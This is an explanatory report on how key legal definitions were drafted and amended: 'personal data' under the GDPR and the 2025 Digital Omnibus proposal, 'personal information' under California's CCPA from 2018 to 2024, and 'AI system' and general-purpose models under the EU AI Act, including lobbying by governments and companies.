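He thought lobbying was only part of the explanation, because most of the people involved already believed that collecting and exchanging data brought progress and security, and this belief limited the options they considered. A match between a position paper and a law is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because governments may have wanted the same thing anyway.

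The treatment of coded data does not fit his overall finding. The Council's version was stricter because it had no presumption in favour of profiling and stated that coded data was personal if someone could trace it to a person. Influence over a whole law is therefore a poor guide to what shaped a single definition in it.

### The ruling on the bank's shareholders

The enacted law left the analytics firm's position unclear. The Court of Justice of the EU, the highest court on EU law, gradually moved towards the relative reading. *Pseudonymised data in clinical trials*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two of the court's rulings. In *Breyer* (2016), a visitor's changing internet address was personal data for a website operator that had the means to identify the visitor. In *Scania* (2023), a vehicle identification number was not in itself personal data for the manufacturer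 but was for a business that could link it to an owner.

The next case closely resembled the pharmacy example. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Spain's Banco Popular into resolution, a procedure that replaces ordinary insolvency. It then asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* recounts that the Board gave each comment a random 33-character code, removed the names, and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Deloitte never received the database that linked codes to people. Several shareholders complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the Board, and the Board challenged the reprimand in court.

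On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". Coding can, depending on the circumstances, prevent anyone but the controller from identifying people. But the Court also held that the Board's duty to inform people depended on what the Board itself knew when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy chain must tell its customers about the analytics firm even if the list is not personal data once the firm receives it.

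The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

Eleven weeks later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that came with a separate proposal to amend the AI Act. Its stated aim for the GDPR was to simplify and clarify the rules while keeping the highest level of protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The package would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, which Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Déjà vu in data protection law*, reproduces. Applied to the example, they mean the following:

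- The list is not necessarily personal data for the analytics firm merely because the pharmacy chain can identify the customers.
- It is not personal data for the firm if the firm cannot identify them by means that the firm is reasonably likely to use.
- It does not become personal data for the firm merely because a potential later recipient could identify them.

A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when coded data stops being personal for certain organisations. It would have done this through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts without a new law.

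The law needed clarifying. The recital in the GDPR counts the means of "another person", while the Court had adopted a relative reading, and a firm without the key might reasonably want to know which to follow. The first two additions are close to the ruling. A proposed recital also used the Court's own test, under which a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. Campaigners had attacked a similar phrase about effort in Karim's amendment twelve years earlier.

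The sentence about later recipients is harder to defend as a restatement. In *Scania*, the Court said that when a manufacturer passes vehicle numbers to a business that can identify the owners, the numbers are indirectly personal data for the manufacturer too. Suppose the analytics firm sells its list to an advertiser that holds the customers' names. *Scania* suggests that the firm is then handling personal data, while the Commission's sentence gives the firm an argument that it is not. Reading "potential" to exclude a buyer the firm has already found might reconcile the two, but the proposal did not explain the word.

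Stalla-Bourdillon, who co-directs a privacy research centre in Brussels, objects that the proposal took only part of the Court's reasoning. The Court wrote that coding "may" prevent identification "depending on the circumstances", which allows judges to ask what the recipient does with the data. She would accept a claim that data is anonymous when the recipient's work has nothing to do with evaluating individuals, but not when the recipient builds profiles of them. Under the new wording, a firm could claim that data is anonymous because it lacks the skill to identify anyone.

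She also compares the proposal with rules elsewhere. Britain's data protection regulator asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone, a test that covers a thief who steals the list from the analytics firm. Under one of two methods in American health privacy law, an expert must find the risk of identification "very small" and document the analysis. The proposal included neither requirement. After Britain left the EU, its government also tried to rewrite the definition of personal data, but the law passed in 2025 omitted that change.

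According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the Commission had already argued in court for a low threshold for treating data as anonymous. Its proposal would have written more of that view into law than the judges had accepted, while calling the change codification. Senator Link's 2016 amendment in Illinois had similarly presented a disputed reading as existing law. The evidence suggests that the Commission's proposal was a technical correction that also advanced a policy it favoured, but does not identify any company as the source of the wording. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* argues that less privacy-friendly parties had guided an earlier leaked draft, but bases this on how closely the draft matched their views.

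### The authorities' opinion and the Council's deletion

In a joint opinion on the package in February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, urged Parliament and the Council to reject the new definition. According to EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they objected that the changes "go far beyond a targeted or technical amendment", exceed the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they also thought a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't.

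The authorities had a stake in the outcome. Article 41a would have given the Commission power over a question on which the EDPB was finishing its own guidance, and the EDPS had just seen the Court reject the idea that coded data is always personal. But *Scania* supports their objection to the sentence on later recipients, and Stalla-Bourdillon, an outside academic, had reached a similar view before they published.

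The Council's first compromise text, also from February, removed the new definition and Article 41a. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* said this buried the Commission's plan to reopen the GDPR. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition as the Court had most recently interpreted it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to addressing the subject "without changing the definition".

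The compromise roughly followed that course. It replaced the Commission's recital on pseudonymisation with a new one. In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), the campaign group EDRi warned that the new recital would encourage companies to treat coded data as outside the GDPR, even though they can often identify people by combining data sets. The wording of the definition would stay the same, but a judge might still rely on the recital in a borderline case.

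The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This looks like a compromise between governments that wanted more room for data use, which got a clarification, and those that wanted to protect the GDPR, which kept its central definition. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), still criticised the governments for opening personal data to AI training, so the position as a whole was not a victory for privacy campaigners.

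### Parliament's unfinished position

Parliament had not settled its position by early December 2026. Its civil liberties and industry committees share the work. Tar (2026) reported in July, in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, that Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member drafting the text, said the reform should not amend the definition of personal data. Aura Salla, the EPP co-rapporteur for the industry committee, had supported reopening the GDPR and once ran Meta's lobbying office in Brussels. The draft report left some issues open because the political groups disagreed, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break*.

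Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on the GDPR and online privacy. The Austrian campaign group noyb graded them for its *Ranking* (2026). The results, published as *Data Privacy Ranking* on the website GDPR-OMNIBUS, give each party a score equal to the number of entries noyb judged helpful to privacy minus the number it judged harmful. The EPP scored minus 224, from 24 helpful and 248 harmful, and the Greens scored plus 17. The scores rest on noyb's own judgement of what harms privacy, so they are harder for readers to check than LobbyPlag's comparisons of wording. They also do not show who asked for an amendment, or how many members wanted to restore the Commission's definition.

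On 7 December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split within its largest group, the EPP. Nordic business organisations were still pressing for seven changes to the package. Trilogues on the GDPR amendments cannot begin until Parliament has a position, so the 2016 definition of personal data remains in force.

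## Personal information in California, 2018 to 2024

On 28 June 2018, five weeks after the GDPR took effect, California enacted the first broad consumer privacy law in the United States. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents find out what personal information a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. These rights apply only to data that meets the law's definition of "personal information", which legislators wrote in about a week and have been amending since.

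### A week in June 2018

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had spent millions of dollars to put a stricter privacy law on the November ballot. More than 629,000 voters signed his petitions, according to the findings in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposition 24*, a later ballot measure. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative* records that the initiative qualified on 25 June and that its backers had until 28 June to withdraw it.

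Legislators and companies both had reasons to prefer an ordinary law to the initiative. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* explained that if voters passed the initiative, changing it would take a 70 percent vote in each chamber. An ordinary law can be amended by a simple majority. The legislators' version also limited the damages companies could face.

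Assemblymember Ed Chau and Senator Bob Hertzberg put their alternative into AB 375, which Chau had filed in 2017. The original bill dealt with internet service providers, according to the Arcadia Chamber of Commerce's *Legislation to Establish Internet Privacy Rules in California Clears Two Policy Committees* (2017). Because the Assembly had already passed the bill, the new text needed only the Senate's approval and a final Assembly vote.

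The new text appeared on 21 June, according to Hunton (2018). ANA, a trade association of advertisers, complained in *Sweeping New Privacy Bill on Fast Track in California State Legislature* of very little time for input, though the sponsors accepted some of industry's changes that week. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 26 June, and KPBS (2018) reported that senators already acknowledged it would need changes. "This initiative put us in a spot," Senator Henry Stern said, as quoted by Consumer Watchdog.

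Two days later the Senate passed the bill 36 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 73 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB375*, 2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew his initiative. The votes came a few hours before the deadline (IAPP, *California passes landmark privacy legislation*, 2018).

### Two errors in one definition

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) treats information as personal if it identifies or describes a particular consumer or household, has to do with one, can reasonably be traced to one, or "is capable of being associated with" one. It lists eleven categories of examples, from names and internet addresses to browsing history and "olfactory" information.

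The definition excludes publicly available information, but the drafters made two mistakes in that exclusion. First, it applied to information from government records "if any conditions associated with such information", a clause with no verb. Second, its last sentence said that "publicly available" does not include de-identified data (data that can no longer reasonably be tied to a person) or aggregate data, when the drafters meant that *personal information* does not include such data. Under a literal reading, a company that removed the names from public land records would have lost the exclusion for public records.

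According to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *AB 1355* (2019), the negotiators had sent legislative counsel the correct wording about de-identified data, and both mistakes arose because counsel had so little time. Chau, who authored the 2018 law, chaired the committee, so its account is not neutral. But the business groups that wanted a narrower law described the second mistake in the same way.

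### The first repair, September 2018

Senator Bill Dodd's SB 1121, which Brown signed on 23 September 2018, amended sixteen sections of the new law (LegiScan, *CA SB1121*, 2018). Most of the changes corrected drafting errors, but one affected the scope of personal information.

Under the June text, personal information "includes" the listed examples. Companies worried that an internet address or a purchase record would therefore count even if it identified nobody. SB 1121 changed the definition so that each example counts only if it identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or meets one of the definition's other tests. Committee staff later said that the general definition had already implied this limit, but companies wanted it in writing.

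The condition probably excluded very little at first, because it repeated the phrase "capable of being associated with". The consultant Cook (2019) remarked in *Amendment to CCPA regarding personal information* that almost anything is capable of being associated with a particular person.

### Three bills in 2019

Forsheit, a privacy lawyer writing from the business side, maintains in *A Recap of the Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019) that companies had accepted the 2018 law on the understanding that legislators would fix it. Three of the bills that followed changed the definition of personal information or de-identified data. The committee's April analyses list who registered a position on each bill. In California, a bill's sponsor is the person or group that asks a legislator to introduce it.

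| Bill and author | Sponsor | Support | Opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1355, Chau | Chau himself | Californians for Consumer Privacy, Mactaggart's group | None | Passed 79–0 and 40–0 |
| AB 874, Jacqui Irwin | Business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce | 23 organisations, including estate agents, banks, news publishers and a Thomson Reuters company | None | Passed 79–0 and 40–0 |
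| AB 873, Jacqui Irwin | The same coalition | 30 organisations, including retailers, hospitals and the Internet Association | 11 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Consumer Reports and, unless amended, Mactaggart's group | Passed the Assembly 73–0, failed 3–3 in a Senate committee |

AB 1355, a technical correction, moved the exclusion for de-identified and aggregate data to where the negotiators had wanted it. It also clarified other provisions, such as a rule for consumers "between 13 and 16" that had left unclear whether 16-year-olds counted. The correction narrowed the literal scope of the law, and it may have had a side effect. The definition of "deidentified" depends on whether data can be linked to a consumer, whereas personal information also covers households. A company could therefore argue that the law no longer covers data traceable to a household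 but not to a particular member of it.

### Public records

AB 874 corrected the same misplaced sentence and deleted the clause that had no verb, rather than restoring its missing words. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 874* (2019), the negotiators had meant to exclude government records "where any conditions associated with such information are followed". Irwin's bill also deleted a separate test that kept records covered by the law if a company used them for a purpose "not compatible" with the one for which the government had published them.

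The case for deleting the compatibility test was strong. Under California's public records law, officials release a document without asking why anyone wants it, so there is often no official purpose to compare with the company's purpose. Irwin gave the example of a home seller who objects to a property website publishing the sale price. Nobody could predict whether a court would call that use compatible. Staff added that restricting the use of public records might violate the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court treats creating and sharing information as speech.

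The change still narrowed the definition. Since the CCPA took effect in 2020, it has not required data brokers to delete names and addresses collected from government records, or to stop selling them, when a person asks. A condition that an agency attaches to its records, such as a ban on commercial reuse, no longer affects whether the CCPA covers them. Irwin's sponsors included industries that depend on such records, among them land title companies and credit data firms, so the change served their interests as well as repairing a defect. Sparks, a lawyer who advises companies on privacy, called AB 874 and AB 1355 together a welcome relief for businesses.

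### AB 873 and the word "reasonably"

Irwin's other bill initially proposed a much larger reduction in scope. As amended in March 2019, it would have deleted "capable of being associated with" and "household" from the definition of personal information. It would also have changed "includes" to "may include" before the list of examples, which Irwin called a grammatical clarification.

The sponsors complained that a shop asked for everything it holds on a customer might have to search its security camera footage for that person's face, because it is "capable" of making the match even if it never does. The Chamber of Commerce argued that companies could comply only by gathering everyone's data in one place, where hackers could steal it more easily. Irwin warned that the law's coverage of households could let an abusive spouse or a nosy roommate request someone else's records.

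In *AB 873* (2019), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that "may include" would let a company decide whether data that identified someone was personal information. They thought stricter checks on who was making a request would protect roommates better than removing households from the law. They also suggested adding "reasonably" before "capable" instead of deleting the phrase, and Mactaggart's group wrote that it was open to this. Irwin accepted the committee's amendments. The last version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 873* (2019), dated 2 May, kept households and "includes", and contained the words "reasonably capable of being associated with".

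The main remaining dispute was over the definition of de-identified data. The 2018 law required companies that used such data to have technical safeguards and business processes that "prohibit" re-identification, and processes to prevent accidental release. Irwin called the definition unworkable. Her replacement covered data that did not identify a consumer and was not reasonably linkable to one. The company also could not try to re-identify the data, and it had to take reasonable measures "designed to" keep it de-identified, publicly commit to doing so, and forbid recipients by contract to re-identify it.

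The Chamber defended this as the standard that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had set out in a 2012 report. The passages that committee staff quoted from the report differ from the bill in two ways. The FTC's test was whether a company could link data to a particular "consumer, computer, or other device", while AB 873 mentioned only consumers. The FTC also expected companies to make the public commitment and have the contracts in place, while AB 873 required only measures designed to bring these about. A company that tracks a phone online by its advertising number, without knowing the owner's name, would fail the FTC's test but could try to argue that it passed the bill's.

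In a letter quoted in Malwarebytes' *Changing California's privacy law*, opponents of the bill argued that companies could track and profile people freely as long as they attached no "real name" or similar identifier. At the Senate Judiciary Committee on 9 July 2019, a lawyer for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media said the bill would treat internet addresses and browser fingerprints as de-identified, according to Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail*.

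Forsheit calls the claim about internet addresses "patently false", because the CCPA lists them as personal information. But since SB 1121, a listed item counts only if it meets the general tests. A stronger argument against the claim is that the law defines "consumer" as a resident "however identified, including by any unique identifier", and its examples of unique identifiers include internet addresses. A court might well have held that most tracking remained covered. Opponents had reason to worry about the argument, but they overstated how certain the result was.

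The committee's chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson, proposed instead that a company could refuse a deletion request if it could not reasonably link the request to the data, did not sell the data and did not use it to identify anyone. This would have spared the shop much of its burden with camera footage without changing the definition of personal information. Irwin declined the amendments, saying that they would weaken her bill and that Mactaggart's group was already neutral on it. Her refusal suggests that the sponsors wanted the narrower definition itself as well as relief from impractical searches. Jackson called the bill a "jail-break" of the CCPA. The committee voted 3 to 3, with some senators abstaining, and the bill never passed.

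At the same hearing, Jackson had supported AB 874 as a "clean-up" bill, according to Halpert's *CCPA update*. At that point it dealt with public records and the misplaced sentence. By 6 September, a week before the end of the session, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 874* (2019) also contained "reasonably capable of being associated with", the same words as AB 873. LegiPlex (2019) shows an amendment on the Senate floor that day and no further committee hearing before the Senate passed the bill on 11 September. All 40 senators, including Jackson, voted for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 11 October.

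The added word is best classed as a bargained change. Business groups wanted the phrase removed, committee staff wrote the compromise, and the main privacy campaigner accepted it. The word also fixed an overreach, because the phrase previously had no limit. The shop with the cameras now has a better argument that it need not search its footage. The law still covers data that a company could match to someone with modest effort.

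Supporters of a looser test for de-identified data partly succeeded a year later. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, Mactaggart's second initiative, which replaced the 2018 safeguards with a version of the FTC's three conditions. Unlike AB 873, Proposition 24 requires the public commitment and the contracts themselves, and the company must take reasonable measures to ensure nobody can associate the data with a consumer or household.

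### Broader definitions in 2024

Newsom signed two further amendments on 28 September 2024, and both took effect at the start of 2025. AB 1008, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, states that personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper and video tapes, digital formats such as text and image files, and "abstract digital formats". These include compressed or encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

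Developers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The finished model has no row that holds a person's address, but it may reproduce an address from its training text. AB 1008 makes it much harder for a developer to argue that it holds only numbers and no personal information.

The original definition had no limit on format, so AB 1008 can be read as a clarification, but in practice it broadens coverage. It leaves open what a developer must do when someone requests deletion. Retraining a large model for one person would be very expensive, while a filter that blocks that person's address in the model's answers leaves the weights unchanged. The bill also reuses the word "capable" without "reasonably" before it, so a developer may dispute whether the clause covers a model that produces an address only after thousands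 of contrived prompts.

SB 1223, by Senator Josh Becker, added neural data to the category of "sensitive personal information". Proposition 24 created that category and lets consumers limit how companies use the information in it. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, sponsored the bill. Much neural data linked to a customer was probably personal information already, so the main change was to give it stronger protection.

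The bill defines neural data as information that a device obtains by measuring activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system. This includes brain waves recorded by a headband and nerve signals that a wristband reads to control a computer. The definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a company that guesses a customer's mood from typing speed or facial expression is not handling neural data, even if its guess is as revealing as one based on brain waves.

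## "AI system" in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU enacted it in June 2024. The Act bans a few uses of artificial intelligence and regulates others. Companies that build AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan, must test and document it and make sure that people can oversee it. None of these rules apply to a program that is not an "AI system" under the Act's definition. Even among AI systems, the vast majority face no requirements under the Act, according to the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

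### Four programs in one bank

Suppose that a bank uses four programs:

- A spreadsheet sorts customers by income.
- A credit score estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan.
- An expert system recommends whether to lend by applying several hundred rules that loan officers wrote, such as "refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the last five years".
- A large language model answers customers' questions.

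The credit score uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. A simple score calculates z = −3 + 0.8m, where m is the number of payments the applicant has missed, and converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). An applicant who has missed two payments gets z = −1.4, which gives a risk of about 20 percent. A computer chose −3 and 0.8 because they best fit the bank's records of past loans. A loan officer could have chosen the same numbers by judgement. The formula would be the same, but nothing in it would come from data, and the later definitions depend on that difference.

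### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

*The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2023) sets out the competing versions. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software built with a technique listed in an annex that generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives people had set. The annex had three entries: machine learning; "logic and knowledge-based approaches", including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

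The credit score met this definition as both machine learning and statistics. The list named expert systems, and the language model counted as machine learning. The spreadsheet sort was probably outside, because sorting was not a listed technique. But the third entry on the list was broad enough to include decades-old software for planning delivery routes or analysing surveys. The Commission could also have added techniques to the annex without a new law. Boone, a lawyer in Budapest, thought this power would help the law keep up with technology but make its scope less certain.

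The Council deleted the third entry and the Commission's power in a compromise text of 25 November 2022, which ministers adopted in December. The text defined AI systems as those that operate with "elements of autonomy" and use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to achieve objectives. The Council said it wanted to separate AI from "more classical software systems". Under a recital, a system that only carries out rules people wrote is not AI.

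The definition still covered the credit score after "statistical approaches" was deleted, because another recital described learning as the process of "optimising from data the parameters of the model", which is how the computer chose −3 and 0.8. The loan officer's version of the same formula would probably have fallen outside the definition. The expert system was harder to classify, since the definition included its method but its rules all came from people.

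The Council's change is best classed as a technical correction, because the Commission's list included ordinary software that had little to do with the law's aim. Software companies also benefited, but Boone attributes the reason for the change to the Council's own commentary, not to any company.

On 14 June 2023, Parliament dropped references to techniques from the definition and largely followed a 2019 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Parliament defined an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and can generate outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Boone preferred this text because it was clearer and close to definitions already in use in the United States.

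The definition was also very broad. Credit-scoring software, expert systems and language models all met it. Because it had no list of techniques and the phrase "such as" left the kinds of output open, little in its wording excluded software that sorts a spreadsheet. That exclusion would have had to come from a recital distinguishing AI from simpler software.

### What "infers", "autonomy" and "adaptiveness" do

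The OECD updated its definition on 8 November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators reached a deal. The enacted Article 3(1) follows the update closely. It covers a system that runs on machines, works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" once in use. The system must also infer from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

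Boone shows that many of these words appeared in EU drafts before the OECD used them. The Council had introduced "infers", Parliament had introduced "explicit or implicit" objectives, and the Commission's proposal had included "content" among the outputs. The OECD adopted all three, and the EU then took them back as an international standard. A text-matching program would still identify the OECD as the source, because a match between two texts does not show which used the wording first unless the dates of earlier drafts are also known.

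The "autonomy" requirement excludes very little. The European Commission interprets autonomy as some independence from human control, and says a program has that independence even if a person types in every input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail the test. The sort arguably passes, because it puts the customer list in an order that nobody typed.

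"Adaptiveness" means a system keeps learning after its release, so the same input may later give a different result. A system "may" have this trait but need not, so the term excludes nothing. A language model frozen before release is still an AI system.

The definition therefore separates AI from other software almost entirely by the word "infers". A recital gives the word two meanings. One is producing an output from an input, as the credit score does when it turns two missed payments into a 20 percent risk. The other is deriving a model or algorithm from data, as the computer did when it chose −3 and 0.8. The Commission considers the second meaning essential, and this kind of inference happens mainly while developers are building the system. The loan officer's version produces outputs in the same way but derived nothing from data, so it would not infer in the sense the Commission requires.

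### The guidelines of 2025

The European Commission approved draft guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies still have good reason to follow them. The guidelines settle two of the bank's four cases by classifying language models as AI and excluding ordinary spreadsheets and database sorting.

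It is much less clear whether the credit score counts as an AI system. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the grounds that these systems can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Under the guidelines, many years of use is one sign of this.

This passage wrongly describes logistic regression as an optimisation method. It is a model that developers fit using optimisation. On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only software that speeds up such calculations, and the credit score is still AI. On a broad reading, it covers every logistic regression. That would be strange, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and banks have long used logistic regression for it. It would also conflict with other passages, which count a spam filter trained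 on labelled emails as AI, since a developer could build that filter with logistic regression.

The expert system raises a similar problem. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, but elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. They also list search methods among the techniques of logic-based AI, yet exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. One way to reconcile these passages is to say that the bank's program infers if it combines its rules to reach conclusions that no loan officer wrote down, but not if it only works through a checklist.

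The table shows which programs each version covers.

| Version | Spreadsheet sort | Credit score fitted to past loans | Hand-written expert system | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council, December 2022 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enacted text, 2024 | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
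| Commission guidelines, 2025 | No | Disputed | Yes, if it combines rules | Yes |

### General-purpose models enter the text

Language models counted as AI systems in every version of the Act, but the 2021 proposal hardly regulated them. It attached duties to purposes, such as scoring loan applicants, and a language model can serve thousands of purposes that its developer never chose. The Council and Parliament later added a separate chapter that, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), regulates these models by their capabilities. The name for the models changed twice during the negotiations.

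| Text | Name | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian draft in the Council, November 2021 | General purpose AI system | No duties unless someone gave it a regulated purpose |
| Council position, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | High-risk requirements if customers might use it for high-risk purposes, once the Commission had adapted those requirements |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation model | Its own duties, including reducing risks and checking training data |
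| Enacted text, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Documentation and copyright duties for all, and safety testing for models with "systemic risk" |

The move from "system" to "model" was partly a technical correction. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot with a screen and filters. Other companies can sell hundreds of systems that use the same model. If the duties applied only to systems, the company that trained the model could avoid them by selling the model alone.

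The enacted definition of a general-purpose AI model covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

### OpenAI, Mistral and the French government

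OpenAI's lobbying is the best documented. In June 2023, TIME reported, based on Commission documents it had obtained under freedom of information rules, that the company had sent officials a white paper in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to a proposal to treat systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people might mistake for authentic.

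Parliament's June 2023 text did not include that proposal, and it gave foundation models their own set of duties instead of the full high-risk requirements. The outcome matched what OpenAI had asked for, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so the papers do not show whose request persuaded legislators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly in May that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

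Mistral, a French developer of language models founded in 2023, had closer ties to a government. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which executives of more than 150 European companies warned that Parliament's rules on foundation models would harm Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory and other critics called his role a conflict of interest, which he denied.

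In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and talks between the governments stalled. Reuters reported that a joint paper by the three countries proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. This was a reversal for France, which had proposed applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems while chairing the Council's meetings in 2022. The French company Mistral did not exist then, which fits the view that it influenced the change. But President Emmanuel Macron also gave a broader reason in December 2023, saying that Europe should not regulate technologies that it would then fail to produce.

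The three governments and the companies also argued that a model's risk depends largely on how people use it, and that a developer cannot test it for every possible use. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, therefore wanted the law to regulate products and not the models inside them. Small developers and those who publish their models for free would also struggle to afford the high-risk requirements.

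Supporters of rules for models replied that some risks come from the model itself. If a model has learned to give instructions for a cyberattack, a bank that buys access to it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, but the company that trained it can. Both arguments are sound but limited. They support dividing the duties between model developers and the companies that build products, but not the joint paper's proposal to let model developers regulate themselves.

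### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings in late 2023, had suggested stricter duties for only the most capable models. The Commission developed this into a compromise, which negotiators agreed on 8 December after about three days of talks. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Neither the threshold nor the term "general-purpose AI model" appears in any of the three institutions' starting positions, so negotiators introduced both during the trilogues.

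If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

The Commission said at the time that the threshold captured the most advanced models available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This suggests that negotiators chose the number to fit models they already had in mind, not because research had found that models become dangerous at that point. The models Mistral had released by then were well below the threshold.

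Computing power is a practical test because developers plan and pay for it in advance, so they know before training whether they will cross the threshold. More computing has also usually produced more capable models. It is still an indirect measure, because developers can, for example, improve a model with little extra computing by training it on a stronger model's answers. The Act partly allows for this by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

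The threshold also quickly became outdated in the other direction, as more models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. In 2023 the threshold had covered the best models of one or two companies, but less than two years later the same wording applied to a dozen developers.

The whole chapter was the result of bargaining. Parliament won binding duties, and the three governments won a high threshold for the strictest duties and a large role for codes of practice. The Act also exempts developers who publish their models openly from some documentation duties unless the models pose a systemic risk. The French company Mistral benefited from these terms but did not get the exemption for models that it wanted. In February 2024, after the governments had approved the deal, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral. Some members of Parliament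 then asked whether Mistral had been speaking only for European start-ups.

### "Safety component" and the amendments of July 2026

The general-purpose chapter applies to models, but many other duties in the Act depend on the definition of "safety component". An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, or if it is itself such a product. The 2024 text defined a safety component as a part that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not define "safety function".

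The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not change this definition. The European Parliament proposed the first changes in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 26 March. Parliament wanted the definition to cover a component only if it was necessary for the product to meet EU safety requirements, and to exclude functions intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance, unless their failure would directly create a risk.

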